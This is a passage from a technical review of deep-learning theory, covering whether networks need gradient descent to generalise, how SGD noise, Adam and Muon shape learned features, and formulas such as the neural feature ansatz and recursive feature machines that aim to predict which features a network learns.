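Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went up to 600 training images in ten classes. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm walks randomly through the settings but avoids combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare combinations. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the basic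 network. "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

| Data | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
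| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The accuracy advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This may explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD while another group that used more data found almost none. But accuracies also have less room to differ as they approach 100%. On MNIST, the ratio of errors rose with more data. Random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600.

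Full-batch training beat mini-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons across three architectures and two datasets, so batch noise is not the source of whatever gradient training adds here. Both used Adam, which makes the result more relevant to current practice than one for plain SGD.

There may be no general answer to whether networks need gradient descent to generalize. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a simple (low-rank) matrix from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices together. It proves that guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, becomes no better than ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but becomes perfect as a linear network gets deeper. Gradient descent did well in both cases. In a very wide random network, the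 entries of the product are nearly independent, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the rest. A product of many random matrices, by contrast, already tends to be close to a low-rank matrix.

### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) approximated random fits to compare them with SGD on larger training sets. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopped each run when the network fitted all the training images, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function, so there were about 10³⁰ possible functions.

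They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each function, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network if the network is infinitely wide. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both SGD and the Gaussian process, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random fits. Results for Adam and several other optimisers also agreed well with the Gaussian process, as did those for a network that classified film reviews.

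Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main reason neural networks prefer simple functions that work on new data. They do find smaller differences that depend on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

Their approximation leaves out feature learning, which is part of the question here, because an infinitely wide network of this kind fits the data without changing its internal features, much as in lazy training. Their definition of a function also hides which features a network uses. If every test cow stood on grass, a network that recognises cows and one that recognises grass would count as the same function.

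None of the random-fit experiments checked which features the networks used. Someone could check this by guessing weights until a small network fits data in which two features always agree, then testing it on data in which they disagree. The closest evidence is an example in slides by Chiang and colleagues, where one decision boundary takes up more than 10,000 times the volume of another. Chiang and colleagues raise the possibility that the architecture alone makes networks vulnerable to small changes in the input.

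### Training without batch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) asked whether full-batch training could match SGD on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 reached 95.7% accuracy with SGD in batches of 128, and only 75.4% with the full batch and the same settings. But one full-batch step uses all 50,000 images, so in the same number of passes through the data, SGD took 117,000 steps and full-batch training took 300.

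Training for 3,000 steps raised full-batch accuracy to 87.4%, and capping the size of the gradient raised it to 93.9%. Most of the original gap therefore came from slow and unstable optimisation. To close the rest, Geiping and colleagues doubled the learning rate and penalised the squared length of the gradient for small, fixed groups of images, which raised accuracy to 95.7%.

This penalty imitates the effect of batch noise, because SGD already favours solutions with small batch gradients. Adding it to SGD made little difference, as one would expect if SGD already had most of the benefit. So the experiment shows that the noise is unnecessary, but not that its effect is useless. It also measured accuracy rather than features. The support theorem of Beneventano and colleagues is compatible with this result, since they found that an explicit penalty can have the same effect as small batches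 in their setting too.

The training procedure still flipped and cropped the images at random. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by making ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, studied single-pass training, in which the network sees each example only once, the closest case to language-model pretraining. They trained ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. They also trained a newer image classifier on ImageNet, though for ten passes with randomly altered images. With fresh training data, larger batches consistently did better after the same number of steps, whereas when a smaller dataset was repeated many times,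 small batches eventually did better on unseen data.

Larger batches might have done better because they led to a different kind of solution. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to 512 after 60% of the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with 512 throughout, shifted in time. In a similar experiment, soon after the switch, the model's predictions differed from those of a large-batch model about as much as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random starts differed from each other. They conclude that in single-pass training, SGD takes noisy steps along the "golden path" of noiseless gradient descent.

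A penalty on large weights improved results in single-pass training, so a helpful bias was possible, but noise didn't provide one. The result is therefore not trivial, even though a network that never sees an example twice can't overfit. A more serious limitation is that the comparison averages over ordinary test data. Two models could agree on almost all of it and still rely on different features in the rare cases where those features conflict.

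Neither study conflicts with the finding that gradient descent learns some features before others, because that order arises without batch noise.

### Adam and the size of each step

Even if noise matters little, the choice of optimiser may still matter. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that different optimisers lead to different kinds of solution, and that researchers should design optimisers to produce solutions with the properties they want instead of judging them only by speed.

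Adam is a good test of this view. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. Without Adam's averaging over past steps, every weight moves by the same amount, in the direction set by the sign of its gradient. In the cow and camel example, plain gradient descent moves the background weight twice as fast as the animal weight. With sign-based steps, the two weights move equally and both stop at 1/3. The output for a cow on sand is then 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33, instead of −0.6, so the model still misclassifies the cow but relies less on the background.

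*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a two-layer ReLU network. One class forms a single cluster of points on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well. With gradient descent, every neuron ends up aligned with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight vertical line. With sign-based steps, the neurons for the second class turn towards the two diagonals, so the boundary bends and also depends on the vertical coordinate. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, a bent boundary of this kind has a lower test error.

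The proof uses exact averages over unlimited data, so there is no batch noise. It also uses a simplified loss whose gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes confident, which rules out gradient starvation as the cause. The difference comes from how each method turns the gradient into a step.

Vasudeva and colleagues found that ordinary Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On images of digits placed above photographs, a decoder also recovered the harder feature better from networks trained with Adam. They don't claim that Adam is always better, because favoring simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

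Mingard and colleagues found that Adam and SGD both resemble random sampling, but this does not necessarily contradict the result above. They counted labels on ordinary test images, whereas Adam's advantage on these benchmarks appears where features conflict.

### Muon learns features together

Muon, a newer optimiser designed for weight matrices, goes further than Adam. A gradient matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to approximately 1 before taking the step, so the weights move about as far along weak directions as along strong ones. DeepSeek used Muon to train its language model DeepSeek-V4.

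This reverses the order that Saxe and colleagues found in two-layer linear networks, where gradient descent learns strong features first. In these networks, the response to a feature is the product of two weights, s = uv. If both weights grow from near zero at speed 1, then s = t², and a feature of strength σ is fully learned at time √σ. A feature with σ = 0.25 is fully learned at time 0.5, and one with σ = 1 at time 1.

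Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether this carries over to a nonlinear image classifier. Each training image contained an MNIST digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. In the test images, the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. The network trained with SGD more often predicted the digit shown, while the network trained with Muon more often predicted the digit indicated by the pixel.

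With a brighter pixel, Muon became a better choice than SGD for training networks to recognise digits without the pixel. SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, so it helps when the core feature is stronger and hurts when the shortcut is. That would also explain why Adam does better than SGD on benchmarks with strong shortcuts. However, the pixel experiment compared each network's best accuracy at any point in training, and choosing when to stop would require test images without the pixel.

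Learning features one at a time can also help a network find structure that different tasks share. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple task, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network also worked on the other 35. Its shared layer used approximately four directions, as many as the task needed. The Muon network's layer used many more, which suggests that it had memorised the combinations separately. A small transformer also gave correct answers on related but unseen data when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon.

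### What carries over to large language models

Developers rarely train large language models with plain SGD, so theorems about its exact steps need separate evidence that they apply to those models. In the uvx example, the calculation showing that noise shrinks an irrelevant first-layer weight assumes that both weights have the same learning rate. Adam scales the two steps differently, so the terms no longer cancel. The proof by Tsikouras and colleagues about which exact fit SGD reaches also assumes the plain SGD update. Saxe and colleagues explained why a network learns strong features long before weak ones, but Adam weakens that mechanism and Muon can reverse the order, so their explanation does not justify assuming the same of a language model.

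In gradient starvation, a weight's gradient can shrink because the network is already confident. Adam partly compensates by taking a larger step relative to that gradient. But examples the network already classifies well still count for less than the others, and Pezeshki and colleagues found that changing the optimiser didn't restore the starved feature in their two-crescent experiment.

The evidence about noise carries over better, because Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with Adam. The model is tiny by current standards, but it learned from text it had not already seen, as large models mostly do.

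### Dividing the credit

We can fairly test whether mini-batch noise contributes to an effect by checking whether the effect disappears with full batches, after accounting for the number of steps and the learning rate. It does disappear for the gradual removal of irrelevant inputs from the first layer in small networks that see the same data many times, and for the especially sparse solution that large steps produce in diagonal networks. There is no comparable evidence for single-pass training of language models, where the limited evidence available suggests that the noise contributes little.

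Gradient descent itself, rather than its noise, is responsible for effects that persist without noise but do not appear under random guessing, such as the order in which features grow and the influence of the starting weights. These effects can still depend on the type of gradient descent. The preference for strong features comes largely from making each step proportional to the gradient, and Adam and Muon scale their steps differently.

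The data determine which features predict the label and how often those features disagree. The architecture determines which features are easy to compute from random weights, and the loss determines how much an example still affects training once the network classifies it correctly. In the 600-image MNIST experiment, random fits were right 75% of the time and full-batch training 88.5%, compared with 10% by chance. Most of the improvement over chance therefore didn't require gradient descent, though accuracy alone can't show whether the two kinds of network relied on the same features.

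## Is there a formula that predicts which features a network will learn?

Researchers can compare the features that two networks rely on by measuring how much each network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula that uses this measurement to describe the structure of the weights that training produces. Their formula led to a method that selects features without SGD, and to several attempts to explain or replace the formula.

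### Measuring what the output responds to

So far, "gradient" has mostly meant the slope of the loss with respect to the weights. Here ∇f(x) is the slope of the network's output f with respect to each input, with the weights fixed. The average gradient outer product is

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over n examples. It is a square matrix with one row and one column per input. The entry for inputs j and k is the slope for j times the slope for k, averaged over the examples. Each diagonal entry is therefore the average squared slope for one input.

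If f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² and the three inputs are independent standard normal variables, the slopes with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 2x₂ and 0. The diagonal entries of the AGOP are the averages of the squared slopes, which are 4, 4 and 0, because x₂² averages one. The off-diagonal entry for x₁ and x₂ is the average of 4x₂, which is zero, so the AGOP is diagonal. A method that weights the inputs by the AGOP therefore drops x₃ but keeps x₂, which a simple correlation would miss.

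The matrix also shows which directions in input space affect the output most. If f(x) = x₁ + x₂, both slopes are 1 everywhere, so all four entries equal 1. The output changes fastest along (1, 1) and not at all along (1, −1).

But a steep slope doesn't always mean a large effect. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives a family of examples that includes f(x) = x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁). The cosine term never changes the output by more than 0.1 in either direction, but the average squared slope in x₁ is about 50, compared with 1 in x₂. A network that ignored x₁ would therefore be almost perfectly accurate, even though its AGOP would be completely different from that of f.

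### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the sums of the squared weights attached to each of the layer's inputs, so they show which inputs the layer amplifies. The neural feature ansatz is that after training

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^α

where the AGOP uses slopes with respect to that layer's inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally took α = 1, and later versions allow other powers. Raising the matrix to a power keeps its main directions and changes only their relative strengths.

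Many networks that compute the right function violate this formula. In the earlier exact fit to y = x₁ with four ReLU neurons at 45°, WᵀW is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the first layer amplifies both inputs equally, even though the output depends only on x₁. Tsikouras and colleagues proved that SGD reaches the aligned fits from small initial weights. In those fits, WᵀW is nearly proportional to the AGOP. The formula is therefore a claim about which of the possible fits training finds.

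Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the formula on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks with photographs of faces, it was at least 0.97 for the first layer.

They also used the AGOP to find an unexpected shortcut. A network detected lipstick in photographs with 91% accuracy, but its AGOP was largest around the eyes. They confirmed that the network relied on the eyes by replacing everyone's eyes with those of one person, which lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Replacing the lips in the same way lowered it by less than 4 points.

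Two matrices of this kind can be highly correlated for trivial reasons, so a high correlation needs a baseline, such as its value before training. In one of Tansley and colleagues' experiments, the matrices' cosine similarity, where 1 means exactly proportional, was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards.

### Where the formula is exact

Tansley and colleagues prove the ansatz for linear networks with L layers and find that α must be 1/L. A network with one input and one neuron per layer shows why. If every layer has the same weight w, the output is wᴸx, so its squared slope is w²ᴸ. The first layer's squared weight is w², which is the squared slope raised to the power 1/L.

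The proof requires balanced layers, which in this small network means weights of equal size. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves any initial imbalance, but a penalty on large weights makes the imbalance shrink exponentially. Mini-batch noise can also remove it, as in the earlier network with output uvx and contradictory labels. Full-batch training left that network with a squared slope of zero but a squared first-layer weight of about 3.7, while SGD brought the weight close to zero too.

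For nonlinear networks, the formula can fail even when the network fits the target function perfectly. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) needs only two neurons, one for each input, so WᵀW can be the identity matrix. If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. No positive power of this matrix is a multiple of the identity. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP is still 0.89, so the example is stronger evidence against an exact law than against a useful approximation.

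Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studies the weaker condition that the two matrices share their main directions, even if the strengths along them differ. The ReLU example meets this condition. But Nyström concludes that training doesn't always produce even shared directions, and that whether it does depends on the layer and the scale of the weights. In deeper networks, the matrices could agree closely while several large sources of misalignment remained, because these sources often cancelled one another.

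### Selecting features without SGD

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the ansatz into an algorithm, the recursive feature machine. It is based on a kernel machine, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity between inputs x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each input direction counts. The algorithm works as follows:

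1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all inputs count equally.
2. Fit the kernel machine by solving a system of linear equations for the weight of each training example.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
4. Replace M with the AGOP and return to step 2.

If the first fit to 2x₁ + x₂² is accurate, the new M has entries close to 4, 4 and 0. Two examples that differ only in x₃ then count as nearly identical, which makes the next fit easier.

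This procedure can also strengthen a shortcut. In the cow and camel example, suppose the model is linear and M keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. The first fit gives the animal a weight of 0.2 and the background 0.4. Their squares have a ratio of 1 to 4, and after reweighting, the smallest solution has weights of about 0.06 and 0.47. Another round gives 0.004 and 0.498. The output for a cow on sand goes from −0.6 to −0.88 and then to −0.99. (The full AGOP would leave the weights unchanged, because it treats the combination of animal and background as a single direction.)

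Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed a similar effect in images. They trained a recursive feature machine on images of 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. Over repeated rounds, the machine gave increasing weight to the star, and accuracy on test images with the same star rose from 56% to 100%. In 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the main direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in the first layer of a trained neural network.

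SGD is therefore not essential for selecting features of this kind. A recursive feature machine has no layers of weights to train by backpropagation, the method that computes weight gradients in a neural network, and solving the equations in step 2 adds no sampling noise. But the resemblance doesn't show that SGD works the same way, because the machine reweights the inputs in an explicit step, while SGD could do so only through its weight updates. The basic version of the machine also reweights only the original inputs, so it can't build new features layer by layer.

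The method has some theoretical support. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when a target depends on the input only through a few directions, the AGOP of a fitted kernel model can recover those directions.

On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for neural networks and 82.0% for random forests, which had ranked first among 179 methods in a 2014 comparison. However, the same kernel without feature learning reached 83.8%, so most of the advantage over neural networks came from the kernel. These figures are from 2022, and the method may rank differently today. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method to narrow a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and other researchers have used recursive feature machines to steer language models.

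### Why weights come to match sensitivities

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, start from an exact identity. A change in a layer's input affects the output only through the layer's neurons, so

AGOP = WᵀKW

where K is the AGOP with respect to the neurons' weighted sums. If K is proportional to the identity matrix, the AGOP is automatically proportional to WᵀW, whether or not anyone has trained the network. This weakens the most general of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' theorems as an explanation. It applies to any first-layer weights, but assumes that the later layers are random and, beyond the first hidden layer, infinitely wide.

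In trained networks, K can be far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a target that depended on five inputs and found a cosine similarity of 0.93 between WᵀW and the AGOP. When they replaced K's directions with random ones of the same strengths, the similarity fell to 0.53. Most of the match therefore depended on W and K becoming aligned during training.

The form of the gradient explains how this can happen. For training example i, let gᵢ be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the neurons' weighted sums. A gradient step on this example changes W by a multiple of gᵢxᵢᵀ, and K is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. Each update therefore moves the weights along the same directions gᵢ that make up K.

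The match is exact when there is one training example x and the first-layer weights start at zero. Every update is then a column vector times xᵀ, so W always has the form cxᵀ, and both WᵀW and the AGOP are multiples of xxᵀ. With many examples, the match is usually only approximate. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that it becomes perfect at the very start of training for very wide two-layer networks and random inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Their proof uses matrices computed from the changes in the weights, because large initial weights can hide the match.

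They also tested the explanation by constructing datasets in which the early changes should align poorly, and their theory accurately predicted how poorly. In another experiment, they set each layer's step length separately so that the first layer moved much more than the others. Its weights then matched the AGOP closely even when the initial weights were large. The proof uses infinitely small full-gradient steps, so the alignment comes from the gradient update and doesn't need batch noise.

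### An exact condition at the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with a formula they can prove. It requires a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that input, then once training has converged

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

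The proof takes a few lines. At convergence, the gradient of the penalty with respect to W cancels the gradient of the prediction error. Multiplying both gradients by Wᵀ gives the formula.

A network with output uvx shows the balance. Suppose it has one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and λ = 0.1. Training can settle where u² = v² = 0.9, so the output is 0.9 and an error of 0.1 remains. Without this error, the penalty would keep shrinking the weights. The slope of the loss with respect to x is −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09. Dividing by −λ gives 0.9, which is u².

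In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did, but the match was poor for most of training and improved sharply only near the end. The theorem holds wherever the gradient with respect to W is zero, including at a poor solution, so it doesn't predict which solution training will reach.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 examples have the input (1, 1, 0, 0). On that input, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 0.02 and those for x₃ and x₄ are zero, so x₁ and x₂ dominate the AGOP. But the network needs much larger weights on x₃ and x₄ to fit the rare examples. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the new formula and less than 0.068 for the AGOP.

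This case is artificial, but it shows a risk in using the AGOP to explain networks. The AGOP is an average over examples, so it can miss a feature that matters only in rare ones. For example, a network might respond strongly to an animal's shape only when the background is unusual, and an AGOP computed on ordinary photographs would show almost no sensitivity to shape.

In less extreme cases, the two formulas often agree. For a common type of kernel machine, both add up contributions from pairs of training examples and differ only in how they measure the similarity of each pair. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the two measures were almost proportional on a modular arithmetic task. They also built a recursive feature machine from their own formula. It averaged 85.2% accuracy on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.1% for the original. The success of recursive feature machines therefore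 doesn't show that the AGOP is the only formula that can select useful features.

### Predicting the order and timing

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict what happens during training in two-layer networks with very small initial weights, trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. The loss in such networks often stays level for a long time, drops suddenly as the network learns a feature, and then levels off again.

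The method treats each neuron as either active or dormant, meaning that its effect on the output is negligible, and alternates between two steps. In the first step, while the loss is level, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that most increases its utility, which is the average product of its output and the network's remaining error. Each dormant neuron also grows, at a rate that increases with its utility. When one becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active neurons, and in the second step these adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron.

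For Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network, the method predicts that a feature's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength σ, so a feature with σ = 0.25 should take four times as long to learn as one with σ = 1. The exact equations give a ratio of about 3.2 when both features start at 0.001 and 3.6 when they start at one millionth. The prediction becomes exact only as the initial weights approach zero. Kunin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for diagonal linear networks, but their formula for fully connected linear networks is still a conjecture.

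The main nonlinear test is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 20 numbers, for example, 15 + 8 = 3. Researchers had already found that networks trained on such tasks internally represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, called Fourier features. A wave turns each number into an angle, so adding numbers amounts to adding angles. Researchers did not know why these features emerge or in what order.

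Kunin and colleagues encoded each number by shifting a fixed pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Their network had 18 neurons, each of which squared its weighted input. According to the theory, neurons first align with the strongest wave. Once they have learned it, that wave no longer contributes to the error, and other neurons align with the next strongest. Learning each wave takes at most six neurons, so 18 are enough for all three.

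The remaining loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the unlearned waves, divided by 20. It should therefore start at about 6.56, then fall to 1.56, to 0.31 and to zero. The time a neuron needs to become active is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes learning take about eight times as long, other things being equal. In the experiment, the network learned the waves in the predicted order, and a numerical simulation of the method closely matched the timing.

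This order depends on the encoding. In the usual encoding, each number has its own input and all the frequencies are equally strong, so the random initial weights determine which frequency the network learns first. Kunin and colleagues note that in practice the loss doesn't always fall in visible steps, so the method may apply only in some regimes. Extending it beyond two layers is an open problem.

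### Predictions for deeper networks

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a formula that handles one layer after another. If zᵢ is the input to a layer for example i and yᵢ is the label, shifted so that labels average zero, the formula uses

u = (1/n) Σ yᵢzᵢ and C = (1/n) Σ yᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ

The vector u records which inputs correlate with the label, and C records which products of two inputs do. The layer selects the direction u and the main directions of C. A random nonlinear layer then combines them into new inputs, and the procedure repeats. The procedure requires the data and labels but no trained network.

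In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, the label is −x₁x₂ and the shortcut x₃ usually equals the label. For these data, the formula's vector u contains only the shortcut, while C contains only the product x₁x₂ and selects the directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Dandi and colleagues derive the formula from an approximation to gradient descent in which u pushes on the weights from the start. The push from C is proportional to the weights, which are tiny at first. The network should therefore start to learn the shortcut before XOR, as LaBonte and Muthukumar proved. If the label were x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs were independent, both u and C would be zero apart from sampling error, so the first layer would have no useful directions to select.

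Dandi and colleagues compared the procedure with gradient descent on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The procedure matched or exceeded the accuracy of networks early in training, especially when there were few examples. The approximation holds only for very small initial weights and short training times. It can't predict whether XOR eventually catches up, because the formula uses the original labels throughout and doesn't account for changes in the remaining error.

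### Description or prediction?

Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", by analogy with mechanics in physics. They want it to follow from a basic description of training and to make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. They also want it to cover the training process, internal features and final weights together, and to help with tasks such as designing datasets. They treat the neural feature ansatz as an empirical law, like those of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in data before anyone could explain them. They describe the ansatz as "heuristic and inexact" and the existing explanations of it as partial.

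By these standards, the formulas have different strengths:

| Formula or method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Neural feature ansatz | A trained network | An approximate link between a layer's weights and the output's sensitivity |
| Features at Convergence Theorem | A network trained to convergence with a penalty on weights | An exact condition on the final weights |
| Recursive feature machine | Training data and a kernel | The input directions that matter to the fitted model |
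| Alternating gradient flows | The data, the target and the initial weights | The order, timing and size of each drop in the loss |
| Neural low-degree filtering | Training data and labels | The directions each layer selects early in training |

Only the last three can predict features before the network is trained. A recursive feature machine does so indirectly, by fitting a different model and relying on its similarity to the network. It can predict which parts of a photograph the first layer will emphasise, but not when. Alternating gradient flows give the most detailed predictions, but for the narrowest range of networks. The ansatz applies to the widest range of the five, since researchers have found the correlation in image classifiers and small GPT-style language models, but computing both sides of the formula requires a trained network.

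## Can the history of training explain what a trained network does?

A trained network may have billions of weights, but the program that trained it can be short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People can understand those lines far better than they understand the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn. They conjecture that the same is true of brains.

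The training data also shapes a network, though. The same 100 lines of code could produce a network that recognises cows by their shape or by the grass, depending on the photographs. Adding the training data makes the account complete but no longer short. The list of rules can also be long. Lillicrap and Kording note that unbeatable play at Go needs many rules, and that any small selection of them leaves out a lot of useful information.

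Feature selection could make such an account shorter. If training favours some features in a predictable way, a few facts about the data, such as how strongly each feature correlates with the label, might replace the whole dataset in it.

### What an explanation has to deliver

An explanation of a trained network should include which features its output depends on, why training led to those features, and what the network will do on new inputs. The linear model of cows and camels can be explained this way. It relies mostly on the background because training started from zero and the background cue was twice as large. If the cues had been the same size, they would have contributed equally. The calculation behind this explanation also predicts that the model will misclassify a cow on sand, before anyone shows it such a picture.

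Nobody can do this calculation for a large network, so the answers have to come from experiments. Changing a feature of the input can show whether the network's output depends on that feature. Finding out why the network learned the feature requires changing the training and checking whether the network still learns it, because a record of an ordinary training run shows only what happened and in what order.

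### Blocking a structure during training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that changed the training of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in text. BERT is a transformer, and its attention heads are the parts that bring in information from other words. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. When the model predicts "nests", for example, one head may draw on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. It is an internal feature of the network, not an input variable.

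They first tracked how syntactic attention developed in three training runs. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly as this drop began, and the model's grammar improved soon afterwards. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. The model is right when it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

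This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but something else could have caused both. The dependence was also in doubt because the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' abilities across runs with different random starts. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss, equal to λ times the attention between grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they trained each model further.

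| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training lowered accuracy on BLiMP from 74% to 67%, and the sudden improvement in grammar never occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities. That seems too strong, since 67% is still above the 50% that guessing would give, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. The loss and the GLUE score also got worse, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect general damage to the model. Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve grammar.

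The experiment gives better evidence about why the network learned this structure rather than another. With the penalty in place, the loss had its own sudden drop at around 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model had found an alternative strategy. Lifting the penalty well before then made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly than usual, and made the model slightly better for a while. When the penalty was lifted after the model had learned the alternative, the usual jump in syntactic attention never happened. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models.

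What BERT learned first therefore affected what it could learn later, much as learning one feature can keep a network from learning another. Nobody could have discovered this by studying only the finished model. However, the training used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the result isn't evidence about plain SGD specifically.

### Selecting input variables with a known error rate

Sawaya's procedure for selecting variables addresses a narrower question, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It splits the data at random into two halves and trains a network on each, from separate random weights and for a number of steps fixed in advance. For each input, it adds up the slopes of the output with respect to that input over all the examples in a half. If the two totals are ξ₁ and ξ₂, the input's score can be

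M = sign(ξ₁ξ₂) · min(|ξ₁|, |ξ₂|)

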